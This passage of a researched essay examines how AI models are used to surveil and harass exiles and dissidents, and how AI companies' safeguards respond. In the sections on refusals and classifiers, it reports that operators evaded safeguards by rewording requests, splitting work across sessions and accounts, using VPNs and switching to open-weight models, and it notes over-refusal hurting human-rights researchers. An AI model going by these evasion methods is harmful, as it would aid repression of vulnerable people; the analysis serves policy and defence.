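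A lower fixed cost matters most to someone with only a few targets. Anthropic believes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hacking operations and individuals. The Malian consultant with one subscription is the clearest surveillance example, although the consultant worked for a state. A private individual ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, supervising it with replies of a few words.

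Contractors can spread their fixed costs over many clients. In Kenya, someone used Claude to turn talking points into batches of 50 political posts that looked like the views of ordinary people. The posts praised a minister and attacked opposition politicians, and the same person used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign of government involvement. A contractor could sell the same service to anyone with a grudge.

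New actors still lack some of an established police state's resources. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Leadership Monitor that other autocracies can import Chinese surveillance technology but not the Communist Party, whose reach into society lets it recruit a vast network of mostly volunteer informants. A small state with an AI agent can profile an exile from public posts, but it may have no one who can find out what the exile's cousin has heard. A private harasser has no access to police records and cannot summon a target's parents.

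### Whether labour ever limited rich states

One might object that a state as rich as China could always afford to target anyone it wanted. Carlini and colleagues limit their study to criminals for a similar reason, writing that states attempting sophisticated attacks "already have all the resource they could need" and that the models of 2025 were unlikely to help them much.

Pei (2023), in *The Sentinel State*, argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on human labour, despite its reputation for technology. In a 2024 piece of the same name in The Diplomat, Pei puts the number of agents in the police's domestic security branch at about 100,000. China would need 8.4 million to match East Germany's secret police relative to population. It instead concentrates on priority people and places.

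In *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, an interview by Cheung (2024), Pei estimates that surveillance programmes cover 0.76% to 0.91% of China's population, or between 10 and 13 million people. There are more than 100 of these people for each domestic security agent. If an agent works 1,800 hours a year, each person under surveillance gets about 15 hours of an agent's time a year. Neighbourhood committees, party cells and as many as 15 million informants do some of the additional monitoring. Pei thinks that raising the share of the population under surveillance from 1% to 2% could overwhelm the system.

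Much of what informants report is of little use against dissidents. Pei told Cheung that only about 3% of the information from the largest group of informants is what the authorities call "enemy intelligence", such as the activities of a known dissident. The rest is about society more generally. Language models can do this kind of sorting cheaply, so AI could save officers' time even when people still collect all the information.

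Pei doubts that technology saves money. Cameras in China, for example, need constant cleaning and maintenance, partly because of the dust. This argument applies less to language models, which don't need equipment on every street corner, though a bureau that runs its own models has to buy and maintain servers. Local governments pay 85% of the domestic security budget, and many are short of money, so a city bureau may lack the funds to watch a few hundred more people even if the Chinese state is rich.

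The shortage is worse abroad, where, as Pei points out, China has much less leverage over people and no organisation comparable to the one it has at home. It cannot easily add informants to make up for a lack of officers, so it has to do more of the work online, where models can take over a larger share. A campaign against an exile is therefore easier to automate than one against a dissident in Shanghai, although the exile is harder to reach in person.

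The American case supports the same conclusion, since even the US government did not have enough analysts to write a report on everyone on Peter Hatch's list. The objection does hold for the most important targets, because a state that badly wants to silence one famous critic will pay for 100 or 1,000 hours of work with or without AI. But the cost of labour has protected the people who are lower priorities for the state.

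When Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is not fundamentally changing whom governments target, he was referring to groups rather than the individuals within them. Anthropic writes that in nearly all of its surveillance cases, the operators pursued the same diaspora and dissident communities that their governments had pursued in the past.

Anthropic's investigators may recognise a list of Tibetan or Uyghur activists more easily than a list of people no government has targeted before. Klein's remark applies least well to Mali, because the platform there can produce a dossier on any phone user, even one who has never criticised the government.

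## Whether more targeting silences more people

Keeping a file on every phone user silences people only if someone acts on the files or people fear that someone will. Researchers have not yet measured how AI agents affect dissent, but political scientists have studied what governments did when earlier technology gave them more information about their critics, and how the critics and the people around them reacted.

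### What governments do with better information

During Syria's civil war, the government repeatedly cut off the internet in parts of the country. Shutdowns make it harder for opponents to organise, but they also deprive the government of messages it could intercept. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) therefore expected more targeted violence where the internet worked, particularly in areas the government did not fully control. She used text-classification software to sort records of killings into targeted and untargeted, compared them with internet access in each area, and found this pattern. In preliminary results, Gohdes (2014) had estimated that one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, and fewer than one in ten where there was none.

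These figures are shares of all killings, so a higher share can still mean fewer targeted deaths. One in four of 100 killings is 25 targeted deaths, while one in ten of 300 is 30. The government also chose where to cut the internet, and may have done so where it already planned to shell a whole district. The study therefore shows that internet access and targeting went together, but not that intercepted messages led to the killings. It also did not measure whether survivors spoke out less. Still, in both an exile community and a Syrian town outside government control, the state has few people on the ground but can read much of what residents write.

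Better information may also change how a government divides its money between punishing opponents and keeping everyone else content. People in a dictatorship tend to hide their opinions, so the ruler can't tell determined opponents from the mildly dissatisfied. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that such a ruler has to spend on welfare for everybody, but that once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper.

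Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached some counties earlier than others. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time:

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 of some 320 prefectures had finished it by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical model, and their welfare spending grew more slowly.

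The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Each pilot county detained about 0.095 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have. The average for all counties was 0.13, so Xu describes the number as almost doubling. The increase amounts to about one extra recorded prisoner per pilot county every ten years, or some 60 a year across all 660. The true figure is probably higher, because the data come from human rights organisations' lists, which miss many detentions.

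By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the rest. Xu suggests that the authorities may already have arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then. If people had learned to hide, fewer arrests would be a sign that surveillance had silenced them.

Both studies suggest that governments use better information to choose their victims more precisely. Exiles are harder to arrest once identified, though, because the police who identify them usually cannot detain them.

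### Saudi critics, their followers and their peers

*How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) measured what people said before and after a crackdown. Pan and Siegel identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and early 2017 in connection with their online activity, 36 of whom still had active Twitter accounts. Arabic speakers rated samples of tweets about the government on a scale from −1 (critical) to +1 (supportive).

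| Group | Data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisoned critics | 408,511 tweets by 36 people, of whom 25 had been released | They tweeted less after release and criticised the government less |
| Followers who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted them | About 48 million tweets by some 30,000 users | They did not fall quiet and seemed somewhat more critical |
| Similar critics who stayed free | 365,337 tweets by 14 people | No significant change |
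| The Saudi public | Google searches for the prisoners' names | Searches rose sharply after the arrests, then returned to normal |

The average rating of the imprisoned critics' tweets about the government went from −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release. Within a year it was negative again, but less so than before the arrest. Their few calls for collective action disappeared almost entirely. But their tweets averaged 60 retweets each in the year after release, up from 13 in the year before arrest.

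Pan and Siegel found that imprisonment at least partly silenced the prisoners, but they detected no such effect on anyone else. The evidence that followers became more defiant is weaker. The increase in their criticism was not consistently statistically significant, and the test included only users who had engaged with the prisoner both before and after the arrest, so it left out anyone frightened enough to stop. A separate test partly addresses this problem because it covered all users who had engaged before the arrests, and the number of replies, mentions and retweets did not fall.

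The 14 free critics may also have been safer than they looked. At least two of them, the women's rights activist Hala al-Dosari and the human rights activist Waleed al-Sulais, were living abroad by the time the article appeared. Pan and Siegel acknowledge that some of the 14 may have felt less at risk because they could leave the country.

They expect backlash mainly where repression is public, targets prominent people and gives ordinary supporters no new information about their own risk. More than 8.5 million users in Saudi Arabia had engaged with the 36 critics on Twitter, so a follower who saw a famous cleric imprisoned could reasonably conclude that the police would not arrest everyone who had retweeted him. Arrests of ordinary users might have frightened followers more, and covert repression might have provoked less anger.

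Cheap targeting could change both conditions. An agency that can afford to keep a file on every follower can message each one privately, which does not prompt a hashtag campaign for someone's release.

### What targeted exiles describe

Tweets show whether someone kept posting, but not what harm they suffered for it. Citizen Lab's *No Escape* (2024) interviewed 85 exiled or diaspora activists and journalists between August 2022 and March 2024. The participants came from 24 countries, most often Iran and China, and lived in 23 others. All identified as women, non-binary or gender-diverse, and believed that a state or its supporters had targeted them digitally.

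Many described exhaustion, anxiety, sleeplessness and depression, and one had contemplated suicide. Several were afraid to leave home after a wave of abuse. A Uyghur association leader in the United States had tried to ignore the rumours about her, but could not after trolls published her home address. The pressure and the strain of her work led to a panic attack that put her in hospital.

Surveillance also damaged relationships that activists depend on. Participants watched new acquaintances for signs of spying, avoided places where other exiles met, or switched languages when they heard others speaking their own. One journalist in Germany received a bullying message with surprisingly intimate information about her, and began to wonder whether someone had hacked her phone or a friend was betraying her. An accurate detail can do harm beyond the threat it accompanies, because the recipient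 has to work out who supplied it. An AI agent that finds such details in old public posts could make an exile suspect friends who have done nothing wrong.

The abuse was often sexual. Attackers threatened rape, circulated manipulated nude images and spread rumours about women's private lives, relying on families and neighbours who hold women responsible for the family's honour. They also threatened women's children. Researchers from the project quote an interviewee who said it was "much, much easier to silence" women by pressuring them through their families (*Researchers have a responsibility to provide hope for the future*, The Varsity, 2025).

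Some participants withdrew from activism, at least for a time, while others took the attacks as evidence that their work was hurting the government. Some of those who stayed active stopped attending large gatherings or moved from public speaking to research and organising behind the scenes. A count of people who quit would leave out these people, even though a government that wants fewer critics on television has partly achieved its aim.

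Citizen Lab did not set out to measure how common these effects are, and interviews of this kind can't do so, for several reasons:

- The researchers found participants through their own contacts, referrals and publicly reported cases, so the 85 are not a representative sample.
- They looked for people who were active as human rights defenders or journalists, and probably missed many who had given up.
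- Some participants may have played down the harm to appear strong, and others may have stressed it to show that their work mattered.
- The researchers did not verify individual attacks or establish who was behind them.
- There was no comparison group of similar exiles whom nobody had targeted, and no group of men.

Because of the second limit, the interviews may understate how many people fall silent. They also ended before the AI-assisted operations of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot show whether exiles react differently to machine-written messages.

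### From online work to force

A threat from a stranger is easier to dismiss than one from a government that has detained the recipient's brother. Citizen Lab considers states more likely than private abusers to act on online threats, by detaining or even killing a relative in the home country or by sending someone to assault the target.

A dossier that links an anonymous account to a name also makes it possible to find that person's family. An Iranian journalist told Citizen Lab that her parents had asked her to stop giving interviews because they feared for her brother. Her mother watches her on television with the sound off. Many other participants limited contact with relatives to protect them, and most of the Uyghur participants had not heard from theirs for years. Dirks and colleagues call threats against relatives "coercion-by-proxy" and treat them as a specific feature of how China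 monitors people abroad.

**Informants.** Participants said Chinese authorities also make members of the Uyghur diaspora spy on one another by threatening their relatives. An activist from Myanmar described a quicker method, in which the military used the phones and accounts of people it had arrested to enter the opposition's online meetings. In both cases, coercion at home produces information from abroad that no AI agent could have found on the open web.

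An announced march brings many critics to a known place at a known time. The Chinese state security bureau that asked Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver could have used the answer to photograph participants or disrupt the event, or it could have done nothing with it.

Loujain al-Hathloul, a women's rights activist included in Pan and Siegel's study, was living in the United Arab Emirates when an Abu Dhabi company hacked her device, according to US court filings. The filings state that the surveillance helped the authorities locate and arrest her. They later sent her to Saudi Arabia, which imprisoned and tortured her. Governments can also detain exiles after a host country deports them. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, *Collaboration and Resistance*, Freedom House, 2026).

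Freedom House's database now lists 1,375 physical incidents from 2014 to 2025, including 126 in 2025. At least 54 governments have been responsible, up from 48 a year earlier. The total rose by 156 from 1,219, which is 30 more than the 2025 incidents account for, presumably because researchers also added older cases that had come to light.

The count covers only direct, physical incidents. It leaves out smears, hacked accounts and threatening messages unless someone also detains, deports or attacks the target, and it leaves out pressure on relatives because that is indirect. Detentions and deportations are easier to document because they have dates, places and often official records. A target may never notice spyware and usually cannot prove who sent a threat. It is also unclear how to count digital cases, since a thousand abusive posts could be one incident or a thousand.

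For this reason, the database cannot show whether AI has increased repression. If online threats silenced people more effectively, governments might need fewer kidnappings, and the count would fall. Most of the 126 incidents in 2025 were also detentions (49) or unlawful deportations (48), which generally depend on a cooperative host government rather than on reconnaissance. Thailand, for example, sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, so nobody had to search for them.

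No public case proves that reconnaissance by an AI system led to a physical attack on an exile. Proof would require evidence that an agent produced a particular piece of information, that an official passed it on, and that the attackers used it. An AI company sees only the first step, and the police in the host country usually see only the attack. The absence of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The al-Hathloul filings suggest that digital surveillance can contribute to an arrest, but the tool in that case was spyware.

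### Fear or defiance

One prediction is that precise targeting will frighten far more people than it reaches, because everyone who hears of it will wonder who is next. Another is that abuse will become so common and impersonal that people stop caring, or get angry and speak up. A simple model shows why the people around the target matter so much:

people silenced = N × (q + w × r)

N is the number of people targeted, and q is the share of them who fall silent. Each targeted person has w friends or followers who learn about the targeting, and r is the net share of these who fall silent too. If more become active than fall silent, r is negative. Suppose q is 50% and w is 50. The office in the earlier cost example could target 100 people a year without AI and 285 with it.

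| Reaction of friends and followers | 100 targets | 285 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fall silent | 100 silenced | 285 silenced |
| No reaction | 50 silenced | about 143 silenced |
| 1% become active | 0 on balance | 0 on balance |

If one friend in a hundred reacts, that is enough to double the campaign's effect or cancel it. None of the studies above could have reliably detected such a small shift, which is one reason researchers can accept the same evidence and still disagree about the result.

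There is some evidence that surveillance deters people beyond its immediate targets. Using an experiment, a national survey in China and a comparison around the 2015 explosion in Tianjin, Xu (2022) concluded that both digital surveillance and surveillance by people reduce political participation. Digital surveillance is less intrusive, so Xu expects it to spread without much resistance.

People can also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance in China at first makes people follow rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. The study is about everyday compliance inside China, where most people under a camera never hear from the police. Someone who receives a message naming their child's school may not get used to it in the same way. In a separate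 article, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (2025), Chen and Zhan propose that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and what they think the state intends to do with it.

The two predictions are therefore partly about different kinds of targeting. Generic insults from obvious fake accounts are the most likely to lose their effect, and they made up most of what the AI harassers produced in Padhi and colleagues' experiment. A private threat that contains an accurate address seems much more likely to frighten people, especially if they have relatives within the government's reach. Agents make both cheaper, so the number of messages an agency sends is a poor measure of how many people it will silence.

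Even precise threats may be less effective if the agency rarely carries them out. If it threatens 10,000 people and has enough officers to visit 50 families, only one threat in 200 leads to a visit. Exiles who compared their messages could discover that most of the threats were empty, and might then ignore them. But they would have to trust one another enough to share the messages, and many of the people Citizen Lab interviewed had become more wary of other members of their diaspora.

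## What AI companies can prevent

Exiles can react to a threat only once it has reached them. The company whose model an operator uses can sometimes detect a campaign while the operator is still preparing it, and can at least stop its own model from helping. AI companies do this with several layers of protective measures, known as safeguards.

| Layer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
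| Usage rules | Nothing by themselves; they define misuse | Anyone willing to break them |
| Refusals by the model | One request and the conversation around it | Harmless-looking requests, and work in other conversations |
| Classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers | Recognisable subjects and patterns | Repression described in the words of ordinary research |
| Monitoring of an account | All its sessions together | Work spread over several accounts or companies |
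| Bans | Every account the company can connect to an operator | New accounts, and tools the operator already has |
| Sharing of indicators, such as account names and internet addresses | Activity that another company or an authority recognises | Models running on the operator's own computers |

### Usage rules

Anthropic prohibits using Claude for non-consensual surveillance and profiling, or to violate people's civil liberties and human rights. Read literally, this would stop a reporter from using Claude to investigate a police chief accused of torture unless the chief consented. In the case it linked to the vendor S2T, Anthropic cites a narrower prohibition on "building dossiers on activists, journalists, and political dissidents". This prohibition doesn't cover the reporter's investigation, but whoever enforces it has to know who the target is.

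Rules about where users live are easier to enforce because the company does not have to work out anyone's purpose. Anthropic banned the 16 accounts of the two Iranian security units partly because it does not offer Claude in Iran. OpenAI does not allow access from China. Some users of both companies' models got around these rules with VPNs, which hide a user's location. The rules also shut out Iranian and Chinese dissidents who would like to use the models.

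### What models refuse

According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, the Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spyware and fake login pages for use against people in Iran. This is the best figure for how well refusals work. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests there were or give a refusal rate for the divided work.

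Refusing 90% of requests protects people less than it may seem to, because an operator can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an operator would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused a request will probably refuse a similar one, while a better-disguised request may have much more than a 10% chance. But an operator who succeeds on the 22nd attempt has left 21 refusals in the account's history, which the company can treat as a reason to investigate.

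The police academy student whose report named ten people for "control" needed far fewer attempts, because rewording the request was enough. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in that group of cases. In another case from the group, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

Models often refuse the most alarming part of a job and help with the rest. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria asked for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas in bulk. Claude declined several of these requests but still wrote the profiles and the opening messages. OpenAI describes a user who wanted a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", store them and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. The answer probably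 helped the user little, since such advice is easy to find elsewhere.

### Why single requests look innocent

Whether a task serves repression depends on who the target is and who receives the result, and a user can leave both out of a request. Someone who wants to join a march in Vancouver will ask for its starting point and route, and so will an officer who wants to photograph the marchers. Translating chat messages, removing duplicate names from a list and charting who replies to whom are normal tasks in offices and universities. A telephone company might need much of the same database code as the consultant in Mali.

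Claude also failed to refuse some requests that were not disguised. Some operators in China told Claude outright that it was an analyst serving the Chinese state, and the religious-affairs desk also instructed it to describe the Tibetan administration in exile as illegal and separatist. Claude still wrote the reports. Requests like these should be much easier to catch than divided programming work, so part of the weakness is probably fixable. Anthropic says it is using the findings to train its models and develop new safeguards.

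Stricter refusals would also affect people who investigate repression, because they use the same skills as the people who carry it out. OpenAI's investigators linked fake accounts to each other to trace the campaign against Hui Bo. A human-rights researcher documenting an abduction may need to work out where someone took a photograph, or which officer appears in it. Someone preparing a warning for exiles may need to compile a file on the people harassing them.

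A model usually cannot verify what users say about themselves. In Chen and colleagues' profiling test, GPT-4o refused to profile 30% of the computer scientists, although all of them had consented. A small human-rights group may have no analyst to do the work instead, whereas a ministry can give it to its staff or to an open-weight model. A blanket refusal to work out where photographs were taken or to link accounts could therefore hurt human-rights investigators more than the ministry.

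Harmful requests are rare, so AI companies trying to block them face the same problem that makes an agency's watchlist unreliable. If one in 1,000 requests to locate, link or profile people came from an agency pursuing critics, a classifier with the error rates in the earlier watchlist example would block about eleven legitimate requests for each harmful one it blocked. Having people review the flagged requests would keep most of the legitimate ones from being blocked, but reviewers cost money and users would have to wait.

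### Classifiers and monitoring across sessions

Classifiers work best on subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. Anthropic recently launched a set that looks for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development, whereas a surveillance job can be described entirely in the language of marketing, journalism or database administration. For most of its surveillance cases, Anthropic instead describes detections based on how the banned operators behaved. These should be good at recognising the same operator or a close imitator, but less good with an agency that organises its work differently.

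Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable and Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That finding is only weak evidence that the safeguards deterred anyone, because Anthropic had restricted access to some of these models and the operators were getting what they needed from older ones.

Monitoring an account's sessions together can reveal a purpose that no single session shows. A user who has a set of messages translated on Monday and asks on Thursday which of the writers are short of money appears to want more than a translation. The clearest example in Anthropic's report is a group in Yemen developing guided missiles, which split its work so that no session revealed its full intent. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. Anthropic's investigators eventually found the group, but by then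 it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

An operator can also divide the work among accounts, as the one behind GTG-30006 did with 16 single-user organisations on Claude. Anthropic had to link the accounts to see the whole operation, as an analyst links a dissident's pseudonyms. The company has an advantage because it sees connection data as well as text. It noticed that two of the three linked operations by Chinese security bodies used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. This is weak evidence by itself, because many unrelated customers may share an exit point.

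Monitoring itself reduces users' privacy. A company that searches all its users' histories for signs of surveillance also searches those of the dissidents and journalists who use its services. The more of this material it keeps, the more a hacker or a court order could expose.

### Bans and warnings to others

Anthropic says it banned the accounts in every surveillance case it describes. A ban works immediately, but only on accounts the company knows about, and the operator can open new ones. After OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to misusing OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found the Kenyan operator who wrote political posts in batches of 50. Criminals with a stolen access key don't need an account of their own.

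The Kenyan case also shows why companies share indicators. Each company sees only part of an operation. An AI company may see someone drafting abusive comments, while a social media platform sees the accounts that post them. In the S2T case, Anthropic passed indicators to partners who track surveillance vendors, and these partners might recognise the vendor in places Anthropic cannot see.

Anthropic also shares information with authorities when it considers this appropriate. This can help an exile if police in the host country are willing to protect them or investigate the threat, but a government that deports exiles at their home country's request is unlikely to do either.

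Anthropic banned the S2T account while the platform was still a pilot, but it discovered the religious-affairs desk only after the desk had begun producing daily digests, and the Malian platform only after it was running. Because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, they aren't evidence of how often it catches operations early.

### If the operator switches to another model

The main objection to all these safeguards is that an operator who loses access to one model can use another. Jacob Klein told Axios that some operators have already moved to open-source models. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The police teams behind it already did most of their AI work with open-weight models on their own computers. In several of the tests described earlier, such models performed nearly as well as the leading ones.

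Some operators have a replacement running before an AI company bans them. In Anthropic's report, a Chinese military researcher writing electronic warfare software used a model on an internal network alongside Claude. The missile group in Yemen had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

A ban interrupts ongoing work, such as writing a daily briefing, until the operator finds a replacement for the model, but the operator keeps any tool the model has already built, as happened in Mali.

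Defenders of safeguards can reply that switching still costs the operator something.

**A ban can delay an agency's work.** The religious-affairs desk was producing at least 2,000 investigations a month. If a ban stopped its work for two weeks while it moved to another model, it would produce about 1,000 fewer, though it might catch up later. A delay helps most when the agency needs the information by a certain date, as with the route of a march. It helps less once the agency has written down its method, because a template or manual written for Claude will need few changes for another model, and the next move will be quicker.

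Operators who lose access to American models may have to use worse ones. Some operators in China still use VPNs to reach them, which they would have little reason to do if open-weight models were just as good for every purpose. OpenAI says it cannot tell why the operators in its June 2026 report chose American AI over Chinese models. They may have wanted better English for posts in which they posed as Americans, or they may have been used to ChatGPT. A worse model protects critics if it misses more of them, but if it makes more false matches, it shifts the harm to bystanders, and a careless agency may not mind those errors.

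An agency that uses a foreign company's model shows that company its targets, templates and methods. Anthropic, for example, was able to publish the name and structure of the case-management system that both Iranian units fed information into. An agency that fears appearing in the next report has to keep its sensitive work off the best models or accept the risk. But once it moves that work to its own computers, outsiders can no longer see that work. A company that finds an operation therefore has to choose between banning it at once and learning more while the targets remain in danger.

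Safeguards should be most effective against people with few resources, such as a lone consultant, a small contractor or a private harasser. These are also the new actors AI helps most. They can't easily run a very large open-weight model themselves, but they can rent access to one from a hosting company, which may or may not watch for misuse. Safeguards are least effective against a large police force with its own servers and engineers.

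### The Citizen Lab proposals

In October 2026, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen responded to Anthropic's report with proposals for AI companies. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), they argue that the companies should help curb the misuse of American technology by governments that target people abroad. The proposals are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require companies to address human rights harms they are involved in. The anoni.net community summarises the proposals in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

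Pundyk and colleagues want companies to treat transnational repression as its own kind of threat, distinct from domestic surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations and surveillance. A campaign against one exile may span all three, with a phishing message, a batch of insults and a dossier. The Syrian recruitment case combined surveillance with a plan for bots and mass reporting against Uyghur journalists. If a different team handled each part, each might see only a minor violation. A shared category would also make it possible to count cases, if companies defined it the same way.

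**Combinations of tasks.** Companies would look for accounts that monitor social media, locate people, profile their vulnerabilities and infer their politics, rather than for obviously repressive words. Each task has innocent uses, but few users need all four. To illustrate why this could work with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to agencies pursuing critics, and that each task appears in 80% of those accounts and 5% of the others, independently of the other tasks.

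| Tasks an account must show before the system flags it | Agency accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular task | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Two | 640 | about 2,500 | 20% |
| Three | 512 | 125 | 80% |
| All four | 410 | 6 | 98.5% |

Requiring all four tasks makes a useless signal very precise, but the system then misses more than half of the agencies. That precision also depends on the tasks being independent, which is doubtful because an investigative reporter who does one of them is much more likely than other users to do the rest. If only one ordinary account in 1,000 did all four tasks, the system would flag 999 ordinary accounts and precision would drop to 29%. A person would still need to review flagged accounts.

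Profiling vulnerabilities is probably the most telling of the four. A reporter may want to know where a militia commander is and what he believes, but seldom needs a list of people who are in debt and have relatives in Xinjiang. The method also fails if an operator gives each task to a different company. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did this by switching between models. To catch it, companies would have to share much more about individual users than they do after a ban.

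**Disclosure and notice.** Pundyk and colleagues praise the detail in Anthropic's report and think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be seeing similar operations. OpenAI also publishes threat reports, but the companies have no common reporting standard, so nobody can compare their findings or tell whether a company that reports no operations has found any.

Another proposal is for companies to warn the communities that an operation targets. Google and Apple already notify users whom they believe a state-backed attacker is targeting, which is simpler because the targets are their own users. If someone uses a Claude account to keep a file on a Tibetan activist, the activist may never have used Claude, and Anthropic may have no way to reach them. The warnings would therefore go to whole communities, in languages and formats they can use.

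Anthropic's report already gives some notice of this kind, for example by naming the Uyghur Post as a target of the planned mass reporting. But Anthropic found the surveillance operations between January and July and published the report on 10 September, so some targets may have waited months for notice. The organisers of a march would need to hear before it took place.

A warning can also do harm. Many of the people Citizen Lab interviewed had already become suspicious of other exiles, and a notice that an agency has profiled Uyghurs, without naming the agency or the people, could make this worse while leaving readers unsure what to do. Companies could make the notice more useful by including what information the operator had sought, such as the venues of particular events, and whether the operator seemed to have sources inside private groups. They may hesitate to reveal that much, because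 the operator would also learn what they can detect.

The last proposal is that companies preserve evidence. Conversations with a model may be the only record that an official requested a particular person's address. Without them, a court or an investigator could hardly connect that request to a later threat or assault. But the evidence includes the dossiers, so the company would hold details of people's addresses, relatives and weaknesses that would be very valuable to the agency that lost them. The company would need strict limits on who can open the files and how long it keeps them.

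As of 8 November 2026, the anoni.net digest had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI to the proposals. Anthropic's report came out a month before the proposals, so it cannot count as a response.

### When the customer is a government

AI companies can ban a foreign police force that hides its identity, but a government that buys their models openly can negotiate the terms of use. The largest dispute over such terms so far is between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

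Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but kept two contract prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the main appeals ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

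The two wordings differ less than they seem to for someone the government is investigating individually, because a ban on *mass* surveillance may not cover a dossier on one critic. It is also unclear whether "Americans" includes foreign students, the people Peter Hatch's analysts wrote reports on. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance", the phrase news reports often use, would cover them more clearly if the government screened them in bulk.

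A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the limits on use to the law, and courts often rule late. More than six months passed between Mahmoud Khalil's arrest and the ruling against the policy behind it. During those months the government maintained that it was acting lawfully, so a supplier with such a contract would have had little basis for refusing to help. But many people would say the limits should be left to the law, since voters can't remove a company's executives.

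In March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two different laws. The department then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could alter its models' restrictions. He cited a time when an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

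Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" and suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode. The company also maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

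The courts have disagreed so far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not use other powers to punish the company for holding to them.

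On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. They also worried that a restricted model might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

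Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive sabotage but not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

That warning matters for the other leading companies. The department was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Hegseth's directive covers the department's AI contracts generally, so these companies presumably face the same demand for "any lawful use". A company that wants a narrower term on domestic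 surveillance now knows that the department moved to replace Anthropic for refusing that demand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court decides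 otherwise.

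## What platforms, data sellers and targets can do

AI companies can act only on what passes through their own models. A campaign against one person also needs things these companies do not supply, such as accounts to post from, a complaint form to misuse, and profiles and records to read. Social media platforms, data sellers and lawmakers can limit access to these, and targets can reduce what an agent finds about them.

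### The price of a fake account

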